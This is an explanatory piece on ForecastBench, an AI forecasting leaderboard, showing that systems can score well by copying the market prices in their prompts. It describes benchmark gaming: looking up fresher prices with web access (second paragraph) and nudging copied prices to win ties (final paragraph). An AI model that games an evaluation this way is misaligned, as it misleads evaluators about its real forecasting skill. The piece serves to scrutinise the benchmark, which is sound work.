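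A model that copies a market's probability is reporting honestly if it believes that probability, and a model with no better information than the market has good reason to believe it. A strictly proper rule rewards the model for reporting that belief. The score correctly measures the forecast's accuracy, but most of that accuracy comes from the traders who set the market price.

Dominus calculates that a system submitting the prices it was shown would have had a Brier Index of 70.93 on market questions in August 2026. About 75% of the leaderboard's entries scored no higher. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying the price unchanged.

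The prices in the prompt are also about ten days old when forecasts are due. On 3,175 questions, the old prices had a Brier score of 0.084 and the current ones 0.077. A system with web access could get the lower score by looking up current prices, without doing any forecasting.

Dominus also tested 527 entries and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was demonstrably better. But the test used the current price, which was harder to beat than the price in the prompt.

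Subtracting the market's score doesn't separate copying the market price from skill. If every system answers the same questions, the subtraction changes all their averages by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026), a developer of forecasting systems, confirms this on 25 ForecastBench rounds. The paper proposes measuring how much adding a system's forecast to the market price improves predictions of the outcomes. By this measure, frontier models improved the logarithmic score by only about 0.001 per question. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, improved it by about 0.09, although that figure comes from a single round in 2024.

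Whether systems copy market prices affects how to read more recent results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that nobody had examined whether the top systems were forecasting independently or just combining market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer.

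A system's forecasts can be close to the market price without being copied from it. About half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where a good forecaster would often agree with the market. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

Copying can also strengthen the incentive to exaggerate forecasts to win first place. Suppose 99 systems copy well-calibrated prices on 250 questions. A system that also copies them has a 1% chance of winning the tie. If it adds 0.1 percentage points to every price, it has roughly an even chance of beating all the others, because it wins if slightly more events happen than the prices imply. This worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.000001 and requires no knowledge of the events.
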